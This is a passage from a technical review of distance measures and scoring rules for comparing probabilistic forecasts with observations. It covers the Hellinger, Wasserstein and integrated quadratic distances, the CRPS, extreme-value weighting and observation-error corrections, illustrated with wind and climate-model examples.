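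Good forecasts can also have distances near the limit of 1 if the observation is much sharper than the forecast. Suppose the forecast wind has a standard deviation of 2 m/s and the observed density has one of 0.1 m/s. A perfectly centred forecast has a distance of 0.83, and one that is 3 m/s off-centre has a distance of 0.91. With an instrument ten times more precise, the distances are 0.95 and 0.97. As the observation becomes exact, the distance approaches 1 for every forecast that has a density, and the differences between forecasts vanish. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also grows as the instrument improves, but the gap between these two forecasts stays at 1.125 nats. The Hellinger distance is therefore much better suited to comparing two broad distributions, as in a climate study, than to scoring a daily forecast against a precise reading.

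Forecasting many quantities at once has a similar effect. Gibbs and Su give the rule that overlaps multiply when the components are independent. Forecast A has an overlap of 0.890 with the observed wind at one station. If it did equally well at 20 independent stations, the joint overlap would be 0.890^20, or about 0.10, and the joint distance would be 0.95. The forecast would be no worse at any station, but its joint distance would differ little from that of a much poorer forecast. The Kullback-Leibler divergences add instead, giving a total of 7.0 nats.

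### Gaps in the forecast

For the earlier forecast ensemble of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and observation ensemble of 6, 7 and 8 m/s, sorted into bins 1 m/s wide, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was infinite. The Hellinger distance is 0.58, since two thirds of the probability overlaps. This avoids the infinite penalty, but the evaluator still has to turn each ensemble into a density, and the choice of bins affects the result. With bins 2 m/s wide, starting at 4 m/s, the distance falls to 0.44, and with a single bin it is zero.

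The forecaster who said that rain was certain, and got an infinite score although it rained, has a distance of only 0.29.

For rare events, however, the finite penalty can be very small. Suppose 1 per cent of observed summer days are hotter than 40 °C, and several climate models reproduce everything correctly except how often such days occur.

| Model's probability of a day above 40 °C | Hellinger distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence (nats) |
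|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0.071 | infinite |

The Hellinger distance treats a probability of zero as slightly worse than a probability of 0.01 per cent. It penalizes a model that never produces extreme heat about as much as a model whose normally distributed temperatures are shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation. People who plan for heatwaves would hardly consider those errors equal. If the missing event happens on one day in a thousand, the distance is only 0.022.

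The distance is also insensitive to where the misplaced probability goes. Nishiyama proves that two distributions with the same mean can be arbitrarily close in Hellinger distance however much their variances differ. Suppose a forecast copies an observed normal density with standard deviation 1, but moves 0.1 per cent of its probability to values around −100 and +100, half to each. Its standard deviation rises to 3.3, yet the distance is again only 0.022.

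A dam operator may prefer the infinite penalty for a forecast that rules out a possible flood, because such a forecast gives no reason to prepare for it. The same penalty is less sensible for models known only from a limited sample. If a perfect model gives an event a probability of 1 per cent, an ensemble of 50 independent runs has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Sorting those runs into bins would then give the perfect model an infinite divergence. Researchers who compare models from small ensembles therefore have good reason to want a finite penalty, even for events that matter.

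## Wasserstein distance as the cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance also gives a finite penalty to a forecast that rules out something possible, but the penalty has no upper limit and grows with how far the forecast misses. If the forecast density is a heap of soil and the observed density is the shape the heap should have, the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of reshaping the heap. The cost of moving some of the soil is its weight times the distance it travels, with probability in place of weight. Gaspard Monge studied this problem for actual soil in 1781, and many people still call the measure the earth mover's distance.

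For the earlier forecast ensemble of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and observation ensemble of 6, 7 and 8 m/s, the lowest-cost plan moves a third of the probability from 5 to 6 m/s, at a cost of 1/3 m/s. Calculating this cost requires no binning or smoothing.

### Quantile functions and the order of the distance

In one dimension, the optimal plan keeps the probability in its original order, from lowest to highest. Suppose a plan moves one load from 5 to 8 m/s and an equal load from 7 to 6 m/s, for a total distance of 4 m/s. Swapping the destinations reduces the total to 2 m/s.

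The quantile function F⁻¹(u) gives the value that has probability u at or below it, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. Keeping the order means moving each quantile of the forecast to the same quantile of the observed distribution. The distance of order p is

W_p(F, G) = (∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p du)^(1/p).

The order 1 Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the quantile functions. The order 2 distance is the root mean square gap, which gives long moves more weight. For the two ensembles above, the distances are 0.333 m/s for order 1 and 0.577 m/s for order 2. The ensembles can have different sizes because the quantile function of any sample is a step function over the same range from 0 to 1.

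Order 1 has a simple picture. If both distribution functions are drawn on one graph, the gap between the quantile functions at u is the horizontal gap between the curves at height u. Adding these gaps over all heights gives the area between the curves, and so does adding the vertical gaps over all thresholds:

W₁(F, G) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt.

### The area metric and Ferson's four wishes

Engineers who test simulation models use this area under the name "area validation metric". Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, a conference paper from 2008, compare a rainfall forecast with four readings of 770, 790, 820 and 865 mm. The forecast is roughly normal, with a mean of 810 mm and a variance of 1,700. The area between the forecast curve and the staircase of readings is about 12 mm. (They print "almost 40 mm", which does not follow from these numbers.)

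Thorarinsdottir and colleagues summarize the properties that Ferson's group wants from such a measure in four points. It should reduce to the absolute error when forecast and observation are both single values, depend on the whole distribution and not only its mean and variance, have physical units, and be "mathematically well behaved and well understood".

The area metric meets the first three requirements. The distance between exact values of 6 and 60 m/s is 54 m/s. Any difference between the two distribution functions adds to the area, and the result is in the units of the forecast quantity.

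Ferson and colleagues consider the fourth wish met because the area metric, where it is finite, is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues take the wish to mean that the measure should reward an honest forecast, which the area metric can fail to do when the observed distribution comes from a small sample.

A weather forecaster issues a different density each day, so there is no single forecast to compare with a month of readings. Ferson and colleagues replace each reading with the probability that the day's forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the area metric measures how far they depart from that even spread. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) notes that the area is large if the forecasts are consistently too high, because the probabilities then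 cluster near zero. Probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, for example, give an area of 0.25, half the possible maximum. This method loses the physical units. It also cannot distinguish a skilful forecaster from one who issues the long-run distribution every day, since the probabilities are evenly spread for both.

### Readings with a margin of error

Ferson's group uses the area between distributions for real variation in outcomes. For measurement error, they represent each uncertain reading as a range and take the smallest area between the forecast and any distribution that fits the ranges. If the observation is between 20 and 50 per cent, a forecast of 30 per cent has a distance of zero. If the observation is between 35 and 75 per cent, the same forecast has a distance of 5 percentage points.

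They argue that forecasters should not have to widen their forecasts to match a poor instrument. Under the ordinary Wasserstein distance, they do have to if the observed density is an error density. Suppose the reading is 6 m/s with a normal error of standard deviation 1 m/s, and the true wind is exactly 6 m/s. A forecast of exactly 6 m/s is right, but its order-1 distance from the error density is 0.80 m/s, while a forecast that copies the error density has a distance of zero.

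Using ranges also has a drawback, because widening them can only lower the distance. If forecasts can also be ranges, a forecast so vague that it cannot be wrong always gets a distance of zero. Ferson and colleagues accept this because they regard accuracy and precision as separate qualities, but separating them is harder for someone who wants a single score to rank forecasters.

### Shift, spread and shape

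For two normal densities, the order-2 distance has a simple formula:

W₂² = (μ_f − μ_g)² + (σ_f − σ_g)².

The first term is the squared difference between the means, and the second is the squared difference between the standard deviations. The table gives the Wasserstein distances of orders 1 and 2 between each of the three earlier wind forecasts and an observed density with mean 6 m/s and standard deviation 1 m/s.

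| Forecast | Order 1 (m/s) | Order 2 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A: mean 7, s.d. 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| B: mean 6, s.d. 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| C: mean 6, s.d. 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The overconfident forecast C is the best of the three under both orders of the Wasserstein distance, but by far the worst under the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the observed density first. The Hellinger distance puts B and C level, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on the difference between the forecast and observed spreads, which is 1.5 m/s for B and 0.6 m/s for C.

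Distributions that are not normal need a third term. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, use a split that Irpino and Romano proposed:

W₂² = (μ_f − μ_g)² + (σ_f − σ_g)² + 2σ_f σ_g(1 − ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two quantile functions. It equals 1 when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, as with any two normal distributions, so the third term is zero. For the two ensembles at the start of this section, the terms are 0.111 for shift, 0.186 for spread and 0.037 for shape. They sum to 0.333, the square of 0.577.

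The split holds only for the squared distance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues omit the square on the left and print d₂(F, G) = (μ_F − μ_G)² + d₂(F₀, G₀), where F₀ and G₀ are F and G shifted to mean zero. This is a slip, because for two exact values 3 m/s apart the distance is 3 m/s, but the printed formula gives 9.

Chen and colleagues plot the spread and shape terms for several models on one chart. The chart omits the shift term, so a climate model that is uniformly 5 °C too warm looks perfect on it.

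### Credit for near misses

The Hellinger distance is nearly the same for a forecast that misses by 10 units as for one that misses by 100. For normal densities with equal spreads, the Wasserstein distance equals the size of the miss, 10 or 100, whether or not the densities overlap.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gave the same score to the two forecasts in the earlier example, which differ only in where they put a misplaced 20 per cent of their probability. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is 4.4 m/s larger for the forecast that puts it between 30 and 31 m/s than for the one that puts it between 8 and 9 m/s, because that 20 per cent has to move 22 m/s further.

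The distance also remains useful as observations become more precise. Of the two earlier forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the correctly centred one has an order-1 distance of 1.60 m/s from an exact observation, and the one centred 3 m/s off has a distance of 3.12 m/s.

The Wasserstein distance's sensitivity to extremes depends on its order. For the earlier forecast that moves 0.1 per cent of its probability out to −100 and +100, the order-1 distance is only about 0.1, but the order-2 distance is about 3. Under order 1, missing rare events by a few units adds little to the distance. If a climate model makes the hottest 1 per cent of days 3 °C too cool and gets every other day right, its order-1 distance is 0.03 °C, the same as for a model that is 0.03 °C too cool every day.

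### Ranking climate models

In *Ranking IPCC Model Performance Using the Wasserstein Distance*, Vissio, Lembo and colleagues (2020) ranked 30 climate models from the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. They compared daily temperature and precipitation from 1997 to 2014 with a reanalysis and an observational rainfall dataset, and included Arctic sea ice for 22 of the models. They averaged each variable over a region, such as the globe or the Tropics, to get one value per day. The observed density was therefore a sample of outcomes pooled across days.

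They divided the range of each variable into 20 equal intervals, calculated the order-2 distance in intervals and divided it by 20. For temperature and precipitation together, the models' average distance was 0.149 for the globe, or about three intervals, and 0.173 for the Tropics. As a benchmark, they scored a second reanalysis, from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), as if it were a model. Its global distance was 0.259, and only one of the 30 models did worse. Nearly all of its error came from precipitation, which reanalyses estimate poorly.

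The Wasserstein distance gave a different ranking from the mean or the standard deviation alone. One Beijing model, BCC-CSM1.1-m, ranked 10th of 22 on the mean, last on the standard deviation, and 21st on the Wasserstein distance for all three variables together. The British model HadGEM2-ES ranked below the related HadGEM2-CC on both the mean and the standard deviation, but three places above it on the distance. Vissio and colleagues suggest that correlations between the variables or finer features of the distributions could explain this. The scaling could also contribute, since they scaled errors in the mean and spread by the reference data's standard deviation, but scaled the distance by the range of all the datasets.

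That scaling removes the physical units. With it, adding one very poor model would widen the intervals and change every other model's score.

Garrett, Harris and colleagues (2024) object in *Validating Climate Models with Spherical Convolutional Wasserstein Distance* that regional averages hide errors that cancel, such as too much rain in one place and too little in another. At each of 7,200 points on the globe, they took a daily weighted average of the surrounding area, out to 1,000 km. They calculated the order-2 distance between the model's distribution and the reference at each point, then combined the results over the globe. They did this for 46 models from the sixth phase of the project (CMIP6) and 33 from the fifth. The table compares their precipitation results with distances based on the global mean alone.

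| Dataset scored against rainfall observations | Local distributions (mm) | Global mean only (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 reanalysis | 1.133 | 0.252 |
| NorESM2-MM, best CMIP6 model locally | 1.335 | 0.167 |
| NCEP reanalysis | 2.490 | 0.581 |
| BCC-ESM1, worst CMIP6 model locally | 3.458 | 0.110 |

The model with the largest local distances has one of the smallest distances on the global mean. Maps of its local distances show large errors near the equator and around eastern Indonesia, where earlier research had found that it produces far too much rain. The newer generation of models improved slightly on the older one for temperature and more clearly for precipitation. Averaging over 500 or 2,500 km instead of 1,000 km hardly changed the rankings.

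Uncertainty in the observations makes these rankings less reliable. For temperature, the two reanalyses, ERA5 and NCEP, are 1.197 °C apart, while the ten best CMIP6 models are all between 1.277 and 1.467 °C from ERA5. As with the Hellinger distance, two models are certain to keep their order when NCEP replaces ERA5 only if their distances from ERA5 differ by more than twice the distance between the reanalyses, or 2.394 °C. Even the best and worst models, at 1.277 and 3.644 °C, differ by only 2.367 °C. The ranking would probably change much less than this worst case allows, but the order of the leading models means little.

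*Spherical Harmonic Optimal Transport* (Houédry, Legheraba and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to moving rainfall across the map instead of probability between values, so its score measures how far a model misplaces rain. The paper compares eight CMIP6 models with ERA5 for 2000 to 2014, once after scaling every model to the same total rainfall and once with the totals unchanged, where the calculation can add or remove rain for a penalty. For December to February, NorESM2-MM ranked first with scaling but sixth without it, while GFDL-ESM4 rose from fifth to first. A ranking by "Wasserstein distance" therefore depends heavily on what is moved and on whether differences in the total count.

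### Units

Converting wind speeds from metres per second to knots multiplies every Wasserstein distance by the same factor, so the ranking of forecasts stays the same. A nonlinear conversion can reverse the ranking. For example, if the wind is exactly 8 m/s, a forecast of 9.5 m/s is closer than one of 6 m/s. But wind power depends on the cube of the speed, and the errors in the cubed speed are 345 and 296, so the forecast of 6 m/s is closer on that scale. The Kullback-Leibler and Hellinger measures do not change under either conversion.

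This sensitivity can be an advantage for forecast users. A wind turbine operator should score power and a sailor should score speed, because the same forecast error affects them differently. In machine learning, *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare et al., 2017) lists sensitivity to scale among the desirable properties of a distance. Choosing a scale is harder when the forecast covers several variables, because someone has to decide how many degrees of temperature equal a millimetre of rain. Vissio and colleagues made that choice through their intervals.

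### Cost and sample size

In one dimension, calculating the distance takes little more than sorting two lists. Points in several dimensions have no single order, so a computer has to search for the optimal plan for moving the probability. Houédry and colleagues note that the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of points. Their global grid has 49,152 points, so an exact calculation would take on the order of 10¹⁴ steps.

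The usual remedy is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a penalty that favours spread-out transport plans and makes the problem much faster to solve. *Learning low-dimensional representations of ensemble forecast fields using autoencoder-based methods* (2025) uses it to compare whole forecast maps and the exact distance for single grid points. The penalty introduces a bias because the cost of moving a distribution onto itself is no longer zero, but evaluators can subtract that cost.

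Another remedy is slicing, which reduces each map to single numbers in many ways and averages the resulting one-dimensional distances. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) recommends it for model evaluation because it is fast, and cites Garrett's method as an example. Garrett's team proved that their version satisfies the triangle inequality, but did not prove that it is zero only for identical distributions.

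Faster algorithms do not make up for a lack of data. Vissio's 20 intervals per variable make 20 boxes for one variable but 8,000 for three, more than the 6,574 days in the record. Without binning, halving the sampling error of the distance takes about four times as many values in one dimension, but about a thousand times as many in ten. Long tails increase the sampling error even in one dimension. Chen and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 and 20,000 values from the same skewed distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and still found an order-2 distance of 0.173 between them after removing the difference in means.

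Evaluators therefore have to limit the comparison to a few variables or to slices. Either choice can hide errors in how the variables vary together. For example, a model may produce the right amounts of heat and drought but too rarely on the same days.

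## The integrated quadratic distance and the continuous ranked probability score

The area between two distribution functions adds up the gap between them at every threshold. Squaring the gap before adding it up gives the integrated quadratic distance, which statisticians also call the Cramér distance:

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend the integrated quadratic distance for any real-valued quantity. It is the score divergence of the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for such quantities.

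For the earlier forecast ensemble of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and observation ensemble of 6, 7 and 8 m/s, the two functions differ only between 5 and 6 m/s, where the forecast function is 1/3 and the observation function is 0, so the distance is 1/9 m/s. As with the Wasserstein distance, the evaluator does not have to bin or smooth the ensembles.

Squaring gives small gaps very little weight. A gap of 0.5 adds 0.25 for every metre per second over which it lasts, while a gap of 0.01 adds 0.0001. Squaring causes most of the differences between the integrated quadratic distance and the order-1 Wasserstein distance.

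### The distance as average differences between draws

An evaluator can also calculate the distance from average differences between values, without distribution functions. Let x be a draw from f and y a draw from g. The difference |x − y| is the length of the stretch of thresholds between them, where one draw is at or below t and the other is above it. At a given t, this happens with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F). Adding up over all thresholds gives the average difference:

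E|x − y| = ∫ [F(1 − G) + G(1 − F)] dt.

For two independent draws x and x′ from f, the same argument gives E|x − x′| = 2∫ F(1 − F) dt, and likewise for g. Subtracting half of each within-distribution average leaves

E|x − y| − ½E|x − x′| − ½E|y − y′| = ∫ [F² − 2FG + G²] dt = ∫ (F − G)² dt.

The distance is therefore the average difference between a forecast draw and an observed draw, minus half the average difference between two forecast draws and half the average difference between two observed draws. The average difference between a member of one ensemble and a member of the other is 11/9 m/s. Within the ensembles, the averages are 12/9 and 8/9 m/s, counting each member's zero difference from itself. The distance is 11/9 − 6/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 m/s, as before.

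For two normal densities, Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, give a closed form. With δ = |μ_f − μ_g| and ρ = √(σ_f² + σ_g²),

d = 2ρφ(δ/ρ) + δ(2Φ(δ/ρ) − 1) − (σ_f + σ_g)/√π,

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It reproduces the earlier 0.244 m/s for wind forecast A and 0.174 m/s for B, and gives 0.069 m/s for the overconfident forecast C.

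### What happens when the observation is a single value

If the observed density narrows to a single value y, G becomes a step at y and the integral becomes the CRPS. In the second form, the average difference within g drops to zero, which leaves

CRPS(F, y) = E|x − y| − ½E|x − x′|.

For the ensemble of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and a reading of 6 m/s, this is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 m/s, the value found earlier by integration.

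A weather centre that already uses the CRPS can therefore adopt observation ensembles at some stations and keep single readings at others, using the same formula and unit for both. It can also keep its software. The CRPS of the example forecast against the observed values 6, 7 and 8 m/s is 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which averages 5/9. Subtracting 4/9, which is half the average difference within the observations, gives the distance of 1/9.

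The percentage improvements that centres publish will change, however. Forecast B's expected CRPS against the observed wind density is 9 per cent lower than forecast A's, but its distance is 29 per cent lower, because the distance subtracts the same amount from both scores. A centre that reports improvement over a reference forecast should not mix CRPS and distance percentages in one series.

Small ensembles need a further correction. If the M members are draws from a distribution F, their expected distance from any g exceeds that of F by ∫ F(1 − F) dt divided by M. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the excess is 0.11 m/s with 10 members and 0.02 m/s with 51. The "fair" version of the score removes this excess by dividing the sum of differences between members by M(M − 1) instead of M². Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Beyond the record*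 to compare weather ensembles of 32, 50 and 64 members. The corrected distance can fall below zero for a good forecast.

### The four wishes

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend the distance because it has all four properties that Ferson's group wanted in a comparison of a model with data. When the forecast and observation are both exact values, their cumulative distribution functions differ by 1 everywhere between the two values, so the distance equals the absolute error. It responds to any difference between the distributions, and it has the units of the forecast quantity because only the probabilities are squared. It is also k-proper because it is a score divergence, unlike the area metric.

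The other measures also each lack at least one desired property. The Kullback-Leibler and Hellinger measures have no physical units. The squared difference between the means does not reflect any other feature of the distributions, and the Dawid-Sebastiani divergence depends only on their means and variances.

Of the measures that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared, only the integrated quadratic distance meets all four wishes. They call it "the only divergence available" that does, but others can be built from different scores. The spherical score is a strictly proper rule that gives a yes-or-no forecast of probability p a penalty of −p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens, with 1 − p replacing p in the numerator if it does not. Integrating its divergence over all thresholds gives a distance that also meets all four wishes, but this distance is not symmetric, so exchanging f and g changes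 the result.

Adding symmetry to the list makes the case much stronger. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, only *kernel scores* have symmetric divergences. Kernel scores have the second form above, but may use another measure of difference in place of |x − y|. On the real line, the CRPS and its constant multiples are the only kernel scores that stay the same when the origin moves and scale in proportion to the units.

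The square root of the distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, but the distance itself does not. A small disagreement between analyses can therefore change a forecast's score by more than the distance between them. If two observed densities are 0.01 m/s apart, a forecast 0.244 m/s from one could be between about 0.15 and 0.35 m/s from the other.

### Errors of location and errors of spread

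Suppose the observed density is normal with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. A forecast with the right spread but a mean 1 m/s off has a distance of 0.271 m/s. A forecast with the right mean has a distance of 0.092 m/s if its spread is twice the observed spread, and 0.046 m/s if its spread is half the observed spread. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen plotted such cases and also found the distance more sensitive to errors in the mean than in the spread.

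For small errors around a normal density, shifting the centre increases the integrated quadratic distance twice as much as changing the standard deviation by the same amount. The two errors increase the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance equally, while the error in spread increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence twice as much as the shift does. This helps to explain why the off-centre forecast A is the worst of the three wind forecasts under the integrated quadratic distance, while the overly wide forecast B is the worst under the Wasserstein distance.

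Resin and colleagues split the distance into parts for shift and dispersion by comparing the central intervals of the two distributions, such as the ranges that hold the middle half of the probability. For forecast A, dispersion accounts for 11 per cent of the integrated quadratic distance but 40 per cent of the area metric. They prove that, for any two normal distributions, dispersion's share of the integrated quadratic distance is never larger than its share of the area metric. They also applied the split to 29 climate models' monthly maximum summer temperatures in Europe. It showed that most models were biased mainly in one direction and that the models' distributions were consistently too wide, neither of which the distance alone would have shown.

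Errors of shape are even harder to detect. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated observations from a normal distribution and compared several fitted forecasts. With 1,000 observations, a log-normal forecast had a better CRPS than the fitted normal one, but the normal forecast had the better logarithmic score. With a million observations, the normal forecasts were best on both scores. An evaluator with a few hundred cases who cares about shape should therefore also use the logarithmic score.

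### Several variables

The second form extends easily to several variables. Replacing |x − y| with the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖ between two points gives the energy distance:

2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

For a single variable, the energy distance is exactly twice the integrated quadratic distance, as Bellemare and colleagues note. If the observation is a single point, half the energy distance is the energy score, which generalizes the CRPS to several variables.

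The energy distance can detect errors in how variables occur together. Suppose half of all summer days are hot, and the hot days are always the dry ones. A climate model gets both frequencies right but makes heat and dryness independent. If heat and dryness are each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the integrated quadratic distance is zero for each variable separately, but the energy distance for the pair is 0.146. For a model with the same frequencies in which hot days are never dry, the energy distance would be 0.586.

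Variables in different units need rescaling first, usually by dividing each one by its observed standard deviation. Otherwise the variable with the largest numbers dominates the score. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also warn that the energy score may lose its ability to distinguish forecasts when there are many variables. They describe the variogram score as a complement, since it compares the differences between pairs of components and is better at detecting wrong correlations. But it misses an equal error in every component, such as a forecast that is 3 °C too warm at every station, so evaluators need both scores.

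### Weights for extremes

An evaluator who cares most about high values can add a weight function w(t) that is never negative:

d_w(F, G) = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² w(t) dt.

The weighted distance is still a score divergence. A weight of 1 above a threshold u and 0 below it gives the ordinary distance after every value below u, in both the forecast and the observations, is raised to u. Other weights correspond to other transformations of the variable. For example, the weight 3t² gives the distance between the distributions of cubed wind speed, so a turbine operator can score power without converting the forecast.

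Scoring only the days on which something extreme happened rewards forecasts that exaggerate extremes. When Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen did this with simulated normal observations, a forecast with a much too heavy upper tail scored best. The weighted distance also counts the days without an extreme, because it weights thresholds rather than days.

Van Velthoven and colleagues use the weighted CRPS to score forecasts of record-breaking weather in 2022, setting the threshold at each place's record for the month since 1979. In their illustration, the record is 40 °C and the forecast is normal with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the forecast is still penalized for the probability it assigned to temperatures above 40 °C, and the penalty is the same for any outcome below the record. For heat and cold records, four AI ensembles scored better than the European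 Centre's physics-based ensemble at almost every lead time. For wind, the advantage shrank at longer lead times and for larger margins over the record.

The weighted score does not measure differences below the threshold. With a threshold of 6.5 m/s, the distance between an ensemble of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and one of 6, 7 and 8 m/s is zero. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore also report the ordinary CRPS.

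Averaging over many places raises another difficulty, because the distance is in physical units. If extremes vary five times as much at one station as at another, the same relative error adds five times as much to the average there. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) proposes a scaled version of the weighted CRPS that gives such places equal importance for large events.

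### Misjudged tails

The main objection to the distance is that it barely penalizes errors in the forecast probabilities of rare events. If a forecast mixes the correct distribution G with a small share ε of another distribution H, its distance from G is ε² times the distance between H and G. The earlier forecast that moves 0.1 per cent of its probability to −100 and +100 has an order-2 Wasserstein distance of about 3, but an integrated quadratic distance of 0.00005.

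The integrated quadratic distance is also small for the earlier climate model that makes the hottest 1 per cent of days 3 °C too cool. If daily temperatures are normal with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the distance is about 0.00016 °C, the same as for a model that is 0.05 °C too warm every day.

If the weight counts only thresholds above the 99th percentile, the distance for the model that misses the heat is several hundred times the distance for the model with the slight warm bias. The weight leaves the error in the tail unchanged and removes the everyday errors that would otherwise hide it.

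Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) show in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* that the repair is only partial. For any weight, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. They also find that the ranking of forecasters can change with the threshold, which gives each forecaster a reason to prefer a different one. Evaluators should therefore fix the threshold before they see the scores.

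One of their examples overstates the problem. The true distribution is heavy-tailed. One forecaster doubles both of its parameters, which at least doubles the extreme quantiles, and another halves both parameters. They write that the CRPS cannot distinguish the two forecasters because both score about 0.7, but their formula gives 0.79 for the first and 0.68 for the second, against 0.58 for the truth. The forecaster who doubles the parameters would tie with one who multiplies them by 0.3.

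Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate distributions by their tail behaviour, so switching to another proper score would not remove the limit. Scores can still differ in how they penalise a particular error. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite for a forecast that rules out a possible flood, even the weighted quadratic distance gives such a forecast a finite and often small penalty. Anyone who uses the quadratic distance but would reject that forecast outright has to check for the error separately.

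## Correcting the score instead of comparing two densities

Every distance described so far needs a density for the observation. An evaluator can instead keep the reading as a single number and account for its error in the forecast or in the formula for the score. The main reason to do this is that comparing the forecast with an error density penalizes the forecaster for the instrument's error, as the Wasserstein distance did with the correct forecast of exactly 6 m/s.

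The integrated quadratic distance has the same weakness. In 2012 Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed scoring a forecast by its quadratic distance from the error density around each reading. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that this score is not proper, because forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by announcing the distribution of the readings instead of the distribution of the truth. In the earlier wind example, the true wind speed has variance 4 and the error has variance 1, so the readings have variance 5. A forecaster who knows all this does best under this score by announcing a variance of 5 instead of 4. Brehmer and Gneiting suggest that adapting the forecast may be better than adapting the scoring rule.

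### Widening the forecast

If the true wind has density f and the instrument adds an independent error, the reading has a wider density, the convolution of f with the error density. For normal densities, the two variances add. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, argued that evaluators should compare the reading with this wider density. With an ensemble, the evaluator adds a random error to each member and then verifies the new members as usual.

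They tested the idea on three chaotic equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963, with ensembles of 51 forecasts. Their main tool was the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation is below the lowest member, between the lowest two, and so on. If the observation and the members come from the same distribution, all 52 positions are equally likely, and 3.8 per cent of observations fall outside the ensemble. In one experiment the ensemble had exactly the right spread, but the observations had errors. Far too many observations fell outside, and the histogram looked almost the same as one from an ensemble with a quarter of the right initial spread and perfect observations. Adding errors of the same size to the members made the histogram flat again.

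Saetra and colleagues then checked the European Centre's three-day forecasts of wave height against buoys and platforms. More than 25 per cent of the observations fell outside the ensemble. After they added errors with a standard deviation of 12 per cent of the wave height, fewer than 10 per cent did. This is still above 3.8 per cent, so the ensemble had too little spread, but the shortfall was much smaller than the raw comparison suggested.

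A reading can also differ from the forecast because a weather model forecasts the average over a grid square, while a station measures one point in it. Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts*, a technical memorandum of the European Centre, estimated this difference from dense station networks by comparing single stations with the average of their neighbours. For temperature on an 18 km grid, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4 °C plus 0.3 times the fourth root of the height difference in metres between the station and the model's terrain. For a station 100 m above or below that terrain, the standard deviation is about 1.3 °C.

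Ben Bouallègue added such errors to the Centre's forecasts for Europe in summer 2018. The CRPS one day ahead improved by about 11 per cent for temperature and 15 per cent for wind speed. Before the change, the wind forecasts for day 1 seemed about as good as those for day 15, which is implausible. Afterwards the CRPS rose with lead time until about day 7, as it should. For extreme events, however, widening the forecasts sometimes lowered the measured skill at longer lead times and on the coarser grids in use before 2010, where the added noise could hide what the forecast predicted.

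### Scores that change with the instrument

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes two problems with proper scores calculated from readings. The scores favour good forecasts of the reading over good forecasts of the truth, and they vary with the quality of the readings.

The wind example shows both. Suppose one forecaster announces the distribution of the truth, with variance 4, and another announces the distribution of the readings, with variance 5. Both have the right mean. The table gives their expected logarithmic scores.

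| Forecast | Against the truth | Against readings | Widened, against readings | Ferro's score, from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 4 | 2.112 | 2.237 | 2.224 | 2.112 |
| Variance 5 | 2.124 | 2.224 | 2.231 | 2.124 |

When two forecasts are scored against readings that contain error, the wrong one gets the better score. Widening the forecasts to account for that error restores the correct ranking, which is why Ben Bouallègue cites Ferro in support of widening.

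The widened score still depends on the instrument. If the station gets a better instrument, with an error variance of 0.25, the first forecaster's score against readings improves from 2.237 to 2.143 and the widened score from 2.224 to 2.142, although the forecasts are the same. If the forecasts also become 0.5 m/s too high on average at that moment, the score against readings is 2.175 and the widened score 2.172. Both are still better than with the old instrument, so a weather centre would report progress when its forecasts had got worse.

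### Subtracting the error variance

Ferro's solution is to change the score so that its average over the possible readings equals the score against the truth. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithmic score against the truth x is

log σ + (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

The evaluator has only the reading y = x + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance ω². Expanding the square gives

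(y − μ)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)e + e².

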